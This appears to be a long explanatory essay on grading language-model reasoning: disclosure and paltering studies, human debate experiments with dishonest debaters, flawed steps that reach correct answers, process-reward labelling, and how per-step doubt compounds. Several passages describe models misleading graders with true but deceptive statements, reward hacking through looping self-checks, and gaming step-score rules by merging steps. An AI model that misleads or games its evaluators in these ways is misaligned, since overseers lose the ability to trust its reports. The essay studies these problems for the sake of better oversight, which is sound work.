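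No company wants to change its behaviour, because one with proof that its treatment is worth 1 earns more by staying silent, and one with proof of 2 earns more by speaking. The company that knows its treatment is worthless now gets 1.17 for it instead of nothing. Companies that truly have no proof bear part of the cost, because their treatments are worth 1.5 on average but sell for less.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers sometimes keep quiet about their firms' prospects, since shareholders can't be sure that a silent manager knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.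 In this setting, some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

The result also holds only if speaker and listener agree on which facts are favourable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that are unsure what their audience wants. The statements must also be precise enough to check. Grossman notes that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is hard to verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. His argument therefore doesn't cover a speaker who uses the iceberg tactic.

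Someone grading a language model's chain is often like the buyer who doesn't know which companies have proof. The chain may cite a search result that supports its answer but omit how many searches the model ran and what else they found. If software that the model can't edit kept a complete log, the grader could treat an unreported result as bad news. Without a log, a grader who assumes the worst will also penalise models that had nothing more to report.

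### Experiments on paltering

Rogers and colleagues define paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from omission because the speaker says something to shape the listener's belief.

In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer intended. The researchers prompted each seller to ask directly about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others replied that they had only ever developed residential property, which was true.

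| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price accepted | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Misleading but true | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie. No difference between them was statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate one. A grader who checked the buyer's sentences for truth would have approved the misleading answer, which cost the sellers about $7 million.

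People recognise paltering much more easily when they know the facts. In a pilot study, 100 online participants read definitions of paltering, lying and omission, then classified short examples that told them what the speaker knew. They identified 2.58 of three palters correctly on average, about the same as for outright lies (2.65). By contrast, the sellers in the land experiment had only the reply, and most of them drew the intended conclusion even though the reply didn't answer their question. This suggests that a grader needs the underlying facts as well as a definition of paltering, although participants did quite different tasks in the two studies.

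Another experiment tested how willing people are to mislead in this way. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. In half the experiment, participants chose between the truth and a lie, "This car has never had problems." In the other half, they chose between the truth and a true but evasive reply, that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 °F. A sale earned the participant a $1 bonus. The chance of a sale was 30% for the truth, 60% for the evasive reply and 80% for the lie. Although the lie was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55% chose it when it was offered, whereas 71% chose the evasive reply. Participants rated the evasive reply as considerably more ethical than the lie.

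The same paper includes a survey in which 52% of 184 executives reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations. That figure deserves more caution. The Many Co-Authors project began after questions arose about other work by Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors. In the project's entry on this paper, *Living #49*, three co-authors state that she was involved in collecting data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

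These percentages come from people who stood to gain from a sale, so they don't estimate how often language models mislead with true statements. Still, step grading could give a model a similar reason to mislead this way, because it penalizes a false sentence but not a true one that creates the same false belief. The risk is greatest if the model is also rewarded for convincing someone. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about AI systems that argue before a judge, describes it as well documented that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading their evaluators.

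### Misleading claims in human debates

Researchers at OpenAI ran into these tactics in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge chooses between them. The judge shouldn't have to check an entire argument, because the honest system can point to the part that is wrong.

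Barnes and colleagues had people play the role of the AI systems in debates about short physics puzzles that the debaters understood well and the judges found confusing. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

Free-form debates didn't reach that standard, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them and steer attention away from weak points. The researchers therefore made both sides divide their arguments into short claims. The debaters picked one disputed claim and spent the next round on it alone. They repeated this until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to decide, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

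This made evasion harder, but it also made judging more like isolated grading. The dishonest debater could approach the puzzle in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that approach. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that the honest debater was then stuck, because the rules required her to challenge one claim, but the problem was in what the claims implied together.

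They fixed this by adding a question to each round: given all the questions and answers in that round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can now choose this question for the next round and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. The added question opens the link between the claims and the answer to dispute, much as a closing line does for the completeness of a proof by cases.

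A judge who could previously settle a debate by checking one narrow fact now has to decide whether a set of facts supports an answer. In a physics puzzle, that may be the part the judge finds confusing. The debaters can help the judge by breaking this question down too, but someone in the debate has to know what is missing. In a debate about the company's treatment, an opponent who knew about the nineteen failures could bring them up and show that one success in twenty is weak evidence. If the company's defender denied that those trials took place, the judge would still need the register or some other record.

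The instructions tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, which makes judging easier. Judges can therefore accept any claim both debaters agree on, and can rule against a debater once they have compelling evidence that the debater misled them. An ordinary grader reads a single chain of reasoning with nobody to contest it, so they can't rely on either rule.

### Pinning down a shifting word

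The iceberg argument comes from these debates, and Barnes and colleagues give its general form. A dishonest debater who wants to establish Y makes an ambiguous claim X. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another, it implies Y but is false. He argues that X is true, that X implies Y, and therefore that Y is true. If his opponent disputes X, he defends the true reading. If she disputes the inference, he switches to the false one. Since each round is about only one of these steps, he never has to defend both with the same meaning.

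The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters were also imprecise and each debater had only 250 characters per round to state an argument. The honest debater could explain that her opponent had changed the meaning of a word, but this used up her limited space and was hard for judges to follow. Barnes and colleagues report that it didn't work reliably.

They introduced cross-examination to solve this. A debater can question a copy of her opponent taken from the moment he made a statement, before he knew which part of his argument she would attack. In the iceberg debate, she asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. If he says the ice alone, she attacks the step from greater displacement to spilt water. If he includes the air, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, since the air escapes instead. If different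 copies give different answers, or he refuses to answer, she quotes the contradiction or refusal.

An AI model can be copied, but human debaters needed a substitute for a saved copy. In one version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered for the debater. In another, whenever an answer came as a surprise, both sides went back to that statement and replayed the debate from there, which depended on some good faith.

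Cross-examination is easier for the judge than the question about misleading implications, because two quoted answers that contradict each other are easier to assess than an argument about buoyancy. The questioning also takes place outside the debate, so it doesn't use up the judge's time. But if the answers are consistent, the judge still has to follow the attack on whichever step they make false. The honest debater also has to find the right question, and a complicated idea may have more possible meanings than she can rule out in the available space. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement in judges' accuracy.

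Even a simple comparison requires an attentive judge. Barnes and Christiano got poor judgements from workers they recruited online, partly because the workers didn't read carefully. They then admitted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. Applicants also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would remain hard for them. Replacing these people with language models is also difficult. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that models in the studies so far have not been very good at judging or debating and would probably need a lot of human feedback, although newer models may need less.

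Both repairs also depend on an honest debater who can tell where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano had no solution for long arguments in which the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step.

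## Wrong steps that still reach the right answer

A misleading argument leads from true statements to a false belief. Conversely, a chain of reasoning can contain a false statement and still end in the right answer. This can happen in four ways, and only one of them can leave a sound argument.

Errors can cancel, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. This happens to divide both numbers by 16, turning 16 into 1 and 64 into 4. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, although the right answer is 1/2.

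An error may also leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, the size of x without its sign. His answer, 5, is still correct.

A model may also jump to an answer it already had. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a model that has to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation. After trying two pairs that fail, it writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without any reason for choosing it, and checks it only for n = 1. While trying to prove that no other pair works, it miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which makes its own pair appear to fail the equation, but it still gives that pair as the only solution.

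Finally, a model may correct its mistake later in the chain. Suppose it has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101:

1. 10101 = 3 × 3367.
2. 3367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime, so the prime factors are 3, 7 and 481.
4. The smallest is 3 and the largest is 481.
5. But 481 = 13 × 37, so step 3 was wrong, and the largest prime factor is 37.
6. The sum is 3 + 37 = 40.

In this chain, steps 3 and 4 are withdrawn, and the remaining steps prove the answer. In the other examples, the bad step is still part of the argument for the answer. A reader can sometimes get a proof by deleting a false line that no other step uses, but then the reader has made the repair. Writing "wait, that's wrong" isn't enough on its own. If step 5 had replaced 481 with 37 without factoring 481, the chain would have stated the answer without deriving it.

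### Valid steps after a false one

The start of this chain comes from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's version, the mistake remains, and the chain ends by adding 3 and 481 to get 484. The addition is correct, and so is the choice of 481 as the largest number in the list. A grader who takes the earlier steps as given should approve both, and would find only one bad step in the chain.

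Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss the same difficulty in *ProcessBench*. If a solver gets x = 2 when x should be 3, the later algebra may follow every rule but use the wrong number, so it is unclear whether those lines are correct. The labels in ProcessBench therefore mark only the first error.

Valid steps that build on an earlier error can also lead to a true conclusion. "All fish are mammals, and whales are fish, so whales are mammals" is valid, though both premises are false. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were correct, especially if there are few possible answers.

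### How often correct answers contain errors

Zheng and colleagues provided early evidence of how often wrong steps still reach the right answer. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public collections. Half the solutions for each collection had correct final answers. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the first error in each solution, using reference solutions as a guide. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed.

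| Problems | Correct-answer solutions | Solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 500 | 51.8% |

The share rose with problem difficulty for all the models, and none did markedly worse than the rest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date. Experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about correct ones, so discarding disputed cases may have lowered the rates.

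Selection alone could produce the increase with difficulty. Suppose that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, and that flawed reasoning does so with probability ε. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use these assumptions to show how luck adds to the reward for correct answers. If a model reasons validly with probability α, the share of its correct answers that come from flawed reasoning is

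ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α)).

If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), only about 1% of a model's correct answers are lucky on easy problems, where it reasons validly 90% of the time. On hard problems, where it reasons validly 10% of the time, the share is about 47%. Flawed reasoning succeeds at the same rate on both, but the model produces fewer sound solutions on the hard problems, so lucky ones make up more of its correct answers. By the same calculation, the share should fall on a given set of problems as models improve.

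Ye and colleagues also took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one example, the problem is to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, using a balance as few times as possible. The solution weighs the first two coins against the last two and bases its conclusions on which side is heavier. But the sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so an imbalance doesn't indicate a counterfeit. The solution still ends with the correct answer, two weighings.

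In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, to problems from a mathematics training set. A language model judged each step. In the 388 solutions that reached the correct answer, it judged 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) to be wrong. Of those 388 solutions, 194 (50%) contained at least one wrong step. The 50% figure is the one comparable with the ProcessBench figures, which count whole solutions.

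The judge had the correct answer and was instructed to assume that the earlier steps were correct. It should therefore approve a step that correctly uses a false result, so the 18.2% leaves out errors carried over from earlier steps. The same rule affects the study's finding that 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. Many of those steps may have been like "3 + 481 = 484". In 18 wrong-answer solutions, the judge approved every step.

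### Six kinds of flawed success

Mang and colleagues examined what the flaws were. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four annotators then studied its correct-answer solutions to problems from four collections and sorted the flaws into six categories:

| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when x is in fact 2 |
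| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Striking the sixes from 16/64 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it even for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the size matters |

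Of these 131 flaws, 73 are neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations or unverified assumptions. In these examples, as in the earlier section on omissions, the solver assumed something that happens to be true without checking or proving it. So a "flawed" correct answer doesn't always contain a false statement, and comparisons between studies depend on how strictly each one treats missing justification.

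In a miracle step, the model jumps to an answer it may already have had. Mang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model give only a final answer, with no reasoning, and collecting its 64 most likely answers by beam search. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem collection. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a miracle step and 63% for problems on which its solutions had other flaws.

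The result is much better than guessing, although having the answer among 64 candidates is a generous test. Answers in the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers before this training. They also considered whether it was using features of a problem to narrow down the answer. For one problem whose answer is 809, its candidates included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which could fit either explanation. They acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is only a correlation, and there were few miracle steps to study.

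To test stronger models, they chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Among the correct answers that each stronger model gave, the flawed ones were:

| Model | Flawed / correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 / 29 | 13.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 / 27 | 29.6% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 11 / 26 | 42.3% |
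| o4-mini | 12 / 25 | 48.0% |

The researchers selected questions that a weak model could answer correctly without a valid argument, and other models are probably more likely to take the same shortcuts on such questions. These error rates show that leading models of 2025 sometimes took these shortcuts too, but not how often they did so on ordinary questions or how often later models do.

### Training on whole solutions

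Rewarding correct answers reinforces a miracle step as strongly as a proof. Mang and colleagues tried rewarding the whole solution instead. For each problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric that targeted the six flaws, for example by asking for a check of a formula's conditions or for a clear link between steps. A small model learned to score complete solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. That score replaced the answer check as the reward for another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base.

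Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10. The rubric model detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model told to look for the six flaws and 0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

Training on the rubrics made a large difference on AIME 2024. Mang and colleagues gave each trained model up to 1,024 attempts at every problem. In the table, a solution is sound if Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted both its reasoning and its answer.

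| Reward during training | At least one correct answer | At least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

With answer rewards, the model had no sound solution to more than half the problems it answered correctly. With rubric rewards, that share fell to about a quarter. Across the evaluation, miracle steps dropped from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips.

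Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics and also judged the results. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts and found that it was accurate (F1 about 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But even a judge that rarely accepts a flawed solution has many chances to accept one in 1,024 attempts, so both figures for sound solutions may be too high. The study also didn't include a version in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from having a capable model as teacher.

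### Labelling a chain that repairs itself

Rubrics that grade whole solutions don't require a label for every step. Methods that label individual steps need a rule for labeling the steps after an error, and different rules give the prime-factor chain very different labels.

Under the main PRM800K procedure, labelling stops at the first error. If step 3 of a six-step solution is the first wrong one, steps 4 to 6 get no labels. Labellers therefore don't have to decide whether step 4 is correct. But any later step that repairs the error also goes unlabelled, so a process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels gets no examples of a model recovering from a mistake.

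Another rule, from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), labels a prefix wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. This suits the uncorrected chain that ends in 484, but applied literally to the repaired chain, it also marks steps 5 and 6 as wrong. Jia and colleagues state the rule for reasoning without self-correction, and say that a simple transformation extends it to chains that backtrack.

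The Monte Carlo estimate, the share of a model's continuations that reach the right answer, can be wrong in the opposite way. Suppose a model continues the chain eight times from each step and succeeds as often as shown below. A "hard" label marks a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

| Step | First-error label | Prefix label | Successes out of 8 | Hard Monte Carlo label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
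| 1. 10101 = 3 × 3367 | Correct | Correct | 7 | Correct |
| 2. 3367 = 7 × 481 | Correct | Correct | 7 | Correct |
| 3. 481 is prime | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Correct |
| 4. The largest is 481 | None | Wrong | 2 | Correct |
| 5. 481 = 13 × 37, so the largest is 37 | None | Wrong | 8 | Correct |
| 6. The sum is 40 | None | Wrong | 8 | Correct |

Three of the eight continuations from step 3 correct the false claim that 481 is prime and reach the right answer, so a "hard" label marks the step as correct. A "soft" label uses the proportion that succeed, 3/8 = 0.375, which at least records that something went wrong. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

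The same credit can make the binary search for a first error pick the wrong step. In the uncorrected chain, the search finds successful continuations after steps 3 and 4, so it moves past both. If no continuation recovers after the final line, "3 + 481 = 484", the search labels that correct addition as the first error and misses the false statement about 481. To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for their model, but they acknowledge that some mistakes remain in their labels.

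Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. Suppose a model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its continuations, and also succeeds in 10% of its continuations from a correct step that leads into difficult work. With eight continuations, each step has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct", since 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. With 32, the chance is about 97%. The extra samples make the difficult step more likely to get the right label, but they also make a false label for the wrong step almost certain. Both steps have the same success rate, so someone has to read how the continuations succeeded to tell them apart.

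### Crediting repairs without crediting mistakes

Grading rules can also penalize a model for exploring and correcting itself. Luo and colleagues score a complete solution by multiplying its step scores. If a PRM gives step 3 of the repaired chain a score of 0.1 and the other five steps 0.95 each, the product is about 0.08. A solution that jumps to the answer in six plausible steps, each scored 0.9, gets about 0.53. A model trained on such scores may learn to leave out its corrections, or to avoid trying anything that might need one.

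Xie, Xu and colleagues try to remove both kinds of mislabelling. They first have a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. Continuations that do so no longer count as successes for that step. In the example, this removes all the successes after steps 3 and 4, so those steps become "wrong", while steps 5 and 6 stay "correct". A careful reader would label them the same way. However, a continuation that replaces 481 with 37 without saying so would pass this check, and one such continuation is enough to restore the hard label.

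The researchers tested the check against human labels from PRM800K. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote the continuations and did the checking, the labels' F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Without the check, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave worse labels than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with F1 scores of about 0.55 against 0.70. This would be expected if more capable models are better at reaching the right answer from a prefix that contains a mistake, but the models also differed in their training.

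A correct step needs a different remedy when every continuation from it fails, because there is no later correction to look for. Xie, Xu and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and use it to score the steps again. They replace a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a set margin, then retrain the PRM and repeat with smaller margins. In one of their examples, a PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gives 40.3 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The final PRM gives it 89.1. For the false claim that 481 is prime, the score falls from 88.9 to 35.8.

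On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary labels to 44.3 with the check and 57.4 after retraining. The improvement in choosing answers was smaller. When each PRM selected one of eight solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote reached 75.8%. Retraining relies on the PRM being right when it disagrees with a label. If it shares a mistake with its training data, its scores could reinforce that mistake.

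Jia and colleagues train a PRM without using continuations. The PRM gives every prefix a probability of containing an error, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong, giving the highest probabilities the most weight. Using only the highest probability failed because the PRM learned to score only the last prefix. The method doesn't credit a step for the results of other continuations, but since the only label is the final answer, a chain that reaches the right answer through wrong steps counts as free of errors. Judging by the ProcessBench figures, this could mislabel about half of the correct-answer chains on problems like those from Omni-MATH.

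Another option is to leave doubtful examples out of training. Ye and colleagues generate more solutions than they need, then keep the correct-answer ones with the highest average PRM scores. One version also drops wrong-answer solutions whose steps score well, so that training doesn't penalize mostly sound attempts for their wrong answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct-answer solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping half at random would be expected to remove about 50%. About a third of the flawed solutions remained.

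Xie, Zhao and colleagues keep the reward for a correct final answer and add separate rewards for individual steps. Rubrics written by GPT-5 list useful steps, known errors and optional insights for each problem, and a language model matches these to steps in the solution. A useful step can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B trained this way gave 14 correct answers, and a judge found no wrong step in any of those solutions. With an older method that gives one rubric score to the whole response, two of the 12 solutions with correct answers contained wrong steps. These numbers are too small to establish that the new method eliminates correct answers reached through wrong steps.

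The same experiments show that training can encourage too much self-correction. With a single rubric score, 48.1% of the model's responses got stuck in loops, repeatedly rewriting or checking earlier work and often never finishing. Xie, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because visible checking raised the score without improving the answer. Separate rewards for each step reduced looping to 26.5%, but they don't fully settle how to treat genuine corrections. The judge must record any known error the solver makes, even one it later corrects, so a model that finds and fixes its mistake may still lose reward for having written it down.

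## How small doubts about single steps add up in long arguments

If every step of a proof is certain, the conclusion is certain however long the proof is. Most other reasoning contains steps that are only probably right, so doubt about the conclusion grows as steps are added. A grader can have good reason to be 98% sure of each step in a 40-step chain and still have little reason to trust the conclusion.

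Probability logic, which studies how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions, has a simple rule for this, due largely to the philosopher Ernest Adams. In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that the premises are false. Writing u for the chance that a statement is false,

u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n).

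The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that the conclusion is false is therefore never more than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false.

We can apply the rule to a chain by treating the correctness of each step as a premise. If there are 40 steps and a 2% doubt about each, the conclusion has at most a 40 × 0.02 = 80% chance of being false. The chance is that high only if no two errors ever occur together and every error makes the conclusion false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 steps are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The conclusion may be true more often than that, since a flawed chain can still end in the right answer. For the rule to guarantee at most a 5% doubt about the conclusion, the grader would have to be 99.875% sure of each of the 40 steps.

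### The preface paradox

David Makinson described a puzzle in 1965 that makes the same point about belief. Suppose a historian has checked all 300 claims in her book and is 99% sure of each, so she believes each one. In the preface she still apologises for the errors that remain. This is sensible because she should expect about three errors, and if they are independent, the chance that there are none is only 5%. But she then believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, although each seems reasonable.

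The paradox depends on the rules that we should believe any claim that is probable enough, and that if we believe several claims, we should also believe that they are all true. Philosophers disagree about which rule to give up. The probabilities don't conflict, since each claim on a list can be 99% likely while the whole list is only 5% likely to be free of errors.

Approving a step is much like believing it. A grader who approves all 40 steps but not the whole chain is no more inconsistent than the historian. But a training system that accepts any chain whose steps have all passed applies the rule about believing things together without tracking the remaining doubt.

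### Shared errors and spare support

Adding up the doubts can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose 20 of the 40 steps take figures from the same table, and the only doubt about those steps is a 2% chance that the table covers the wrong year. Those steps are either all correct or all wrong, so their doubt counts once instead of 20 times. The upper limit on the risk falls from 80% to 42%, which is 2% for the table plus 20 × 2% for the other steps.

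A shared error also makes a second opinion less useful. Two graders who both trust the table will both approve the steps that depend on it.

The sum is also too pessimistic when an argument has more support than it needs. Suppose three witnesses say that a shop was open, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Adding the doubts gives 30%. But if the conclusion needs only two of the three to be right, it loses its support only when at least two are wrong, and the chance of that is 2.8%.

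Two separate arguments for the same conclusion can help in the same way. If each has 40 steps and a 45% chance of being flawless, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flawless is about 69%. If both start from the same doubtful definition, the second argument raises that chance by less.

### Graders who make mistakes

Graders also make errors, and these add up as chains get longer. Suppose that 2% of the steps in a set of 40-step chains are flawed, that a grader catches 90% of the flawed steps but also rejects 2% of the sound ones, and that all these events are independent.

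Out of 1,000 chains, about 446 contain no flaw. The grader approves every step in about 199 of these and wrongly rejects the other 247. It also approves about 17 of the 554 flawed chains. Grading therefore raises the share of flawless chains from 45% to about 92% (199 of 216), but it discards 55% of the flawless chains.

Adding a second grader of the same quality reduces one problem at the expense of the other:

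| Rule | Approved chains with a flaw | Flawless chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 8% | 55% |
| Two graders, and a step fails if either objects | 0.8% | 80% |
| Two graders, and a step fails only if both object | 14% | 2% |

These figures depend on the graders making unrelated mistakes. Two language models trained on similar data may well miss the same flaws, in which case the improvement from 8% to 0.8% would mostly disappear.

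False alarms matter more with real graders, which are often worse than this imaginary one. On PRMBench, GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would approve only about one flawless 40-step chain in 1,800. In practice, its false alarms probably cluster in certain chains, so more flawless chains would pass. Even so, a rule that rejects a chain after one objection is unsuitable for long chains unless the grader almost never objects to a sound step.

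### Averages, products and minimums

Many graders give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a simple verdict, so a developer needs a rule for turning the scores into one number for the chain. Averaging, multiplying and taking the minimum can each favour a different chain:

| Chain | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 39 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
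| B: 40 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| C: 5 steps at 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Chain A has the highest average, although one of its steps is probably wrong. If the scores are probabilities that the steps are correct, the average is the expected share of correct steps. That is a reasonable measure of how much of the work is good, but an argument that needs every step can fail because of a single wrong one.

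The product of the step scores is the right measure if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The product is then exactly the probability that the whole chain is correct, even if the errors are not independent. A process reward model (PRM) sees the earlier steps, so its scores could in principle be such probabilities.

A chain can't be more likely to be entirely correct than its most doubtful step, so the minimum is an upper limit. The chance reaches that limit only if the other steps are never wrong unless that step is wrong too. For chain B, the minimum doesn't reflect the 40 chances to go wrong.

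Multiplying step scores has a practical weakness because the result depends on how the solver divides the argument. Suppose a grader never gives a score above 0.99, even to trivial steps. An easy argument written in 40 steps then scores at most 0.67, while the same argument in ten longer steps can score 0.90. A model trained on this score can raise it by merging steps, which makes them harder to check.

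Whether it makes sense to multiply step scores also depends on what they estimate. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates how promising a step is, so each score already includes doubt about all later steps. If half of the continuations succeed after each of the first four steps, the product of the scores is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, although the model still has an even chance of success. Luo and colleagues multiply step scores, while Ye and colleagues average them.

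### Chains that are mostly correct

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies the difference between per-step and whole-chain accuracy to training. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it will get 99 right on average, but only 37% of its chains will have no errors. A reward for the number of correct steps will therefore be close to its maximum even though most chains still contain an error.

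Rewarding only completely correct chains removes this mismatch but makes learning harder. If a chain has H independent steps, each with probability p of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is Hp and the probability that all are correct is pᴴ. A small increase in p raises pᴴ only pᴴ⁻¹ times as much as it raises Hp, a factor of about 0.006 for 100 steps at 95% accuracy. Emadi suggests rewarding correct steps at first and gradually shifting to rewarding correct chains as the model improves.

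The paper includes an experiment on 50 chains that a language model wrote for GSM8K problems. An automated check scored each step on whether its calculations were numerically consistent. Eight of the 50 chains (16%) had an average score of at least 0.80 but a wrong final answer, and in six of those eight, every step passed.

Emadi presents this as an illustration of what goes wrong when a reward adds up step scores. But the six chains would also get a perfect score from multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one, so a different rule could have helped with two chains at most. The check covered only arithmetic, so it couldn't detect a mistake in setting up the problem or in reading off the final answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the gap between valid steps and a sound conclusion than of any difference between the rules. Emadi also cautions that the check was imperfect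 and that the result doesn't measure how common the problem is.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Even if a grader knows roughly how much doubt an argument contains, someone still has to find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano came across arguments in which neither debater could do this. They call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few of its many steps are flawed.

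The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Mathematicians have fast tests that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, but no practical method for factoring numbers this large. An honest debater says RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors because it fails such a test, and she offers a proof that the test is reliable. Her opponent says it has none. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it.

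The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false, but she can't say which. If she could reliably pick a side of any X that contains a factor, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored the number. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help the judge either, because almost none of the small ranges contain a factor. The dishonest debater can also say that her proof must contain an error although he doesn't know where, so the judge sees two long arguments, each with an alleged error that nobody can locate.

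Checking claims at random seldom shows whether a long argument is sound. Suppose an argument has a million claims, two of which are false. A judge who checks 1,000 of them has about a 0.2% chance of finding a false one, and would need to check about 293,000 for an even chance. If a tenth of the claims were false, 22 checks would find one 90% of the time. Random checking therefore works for short arguments, and for long ones that could be wrong only if many of their claims were false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that these may be the only arguments debate can verify.

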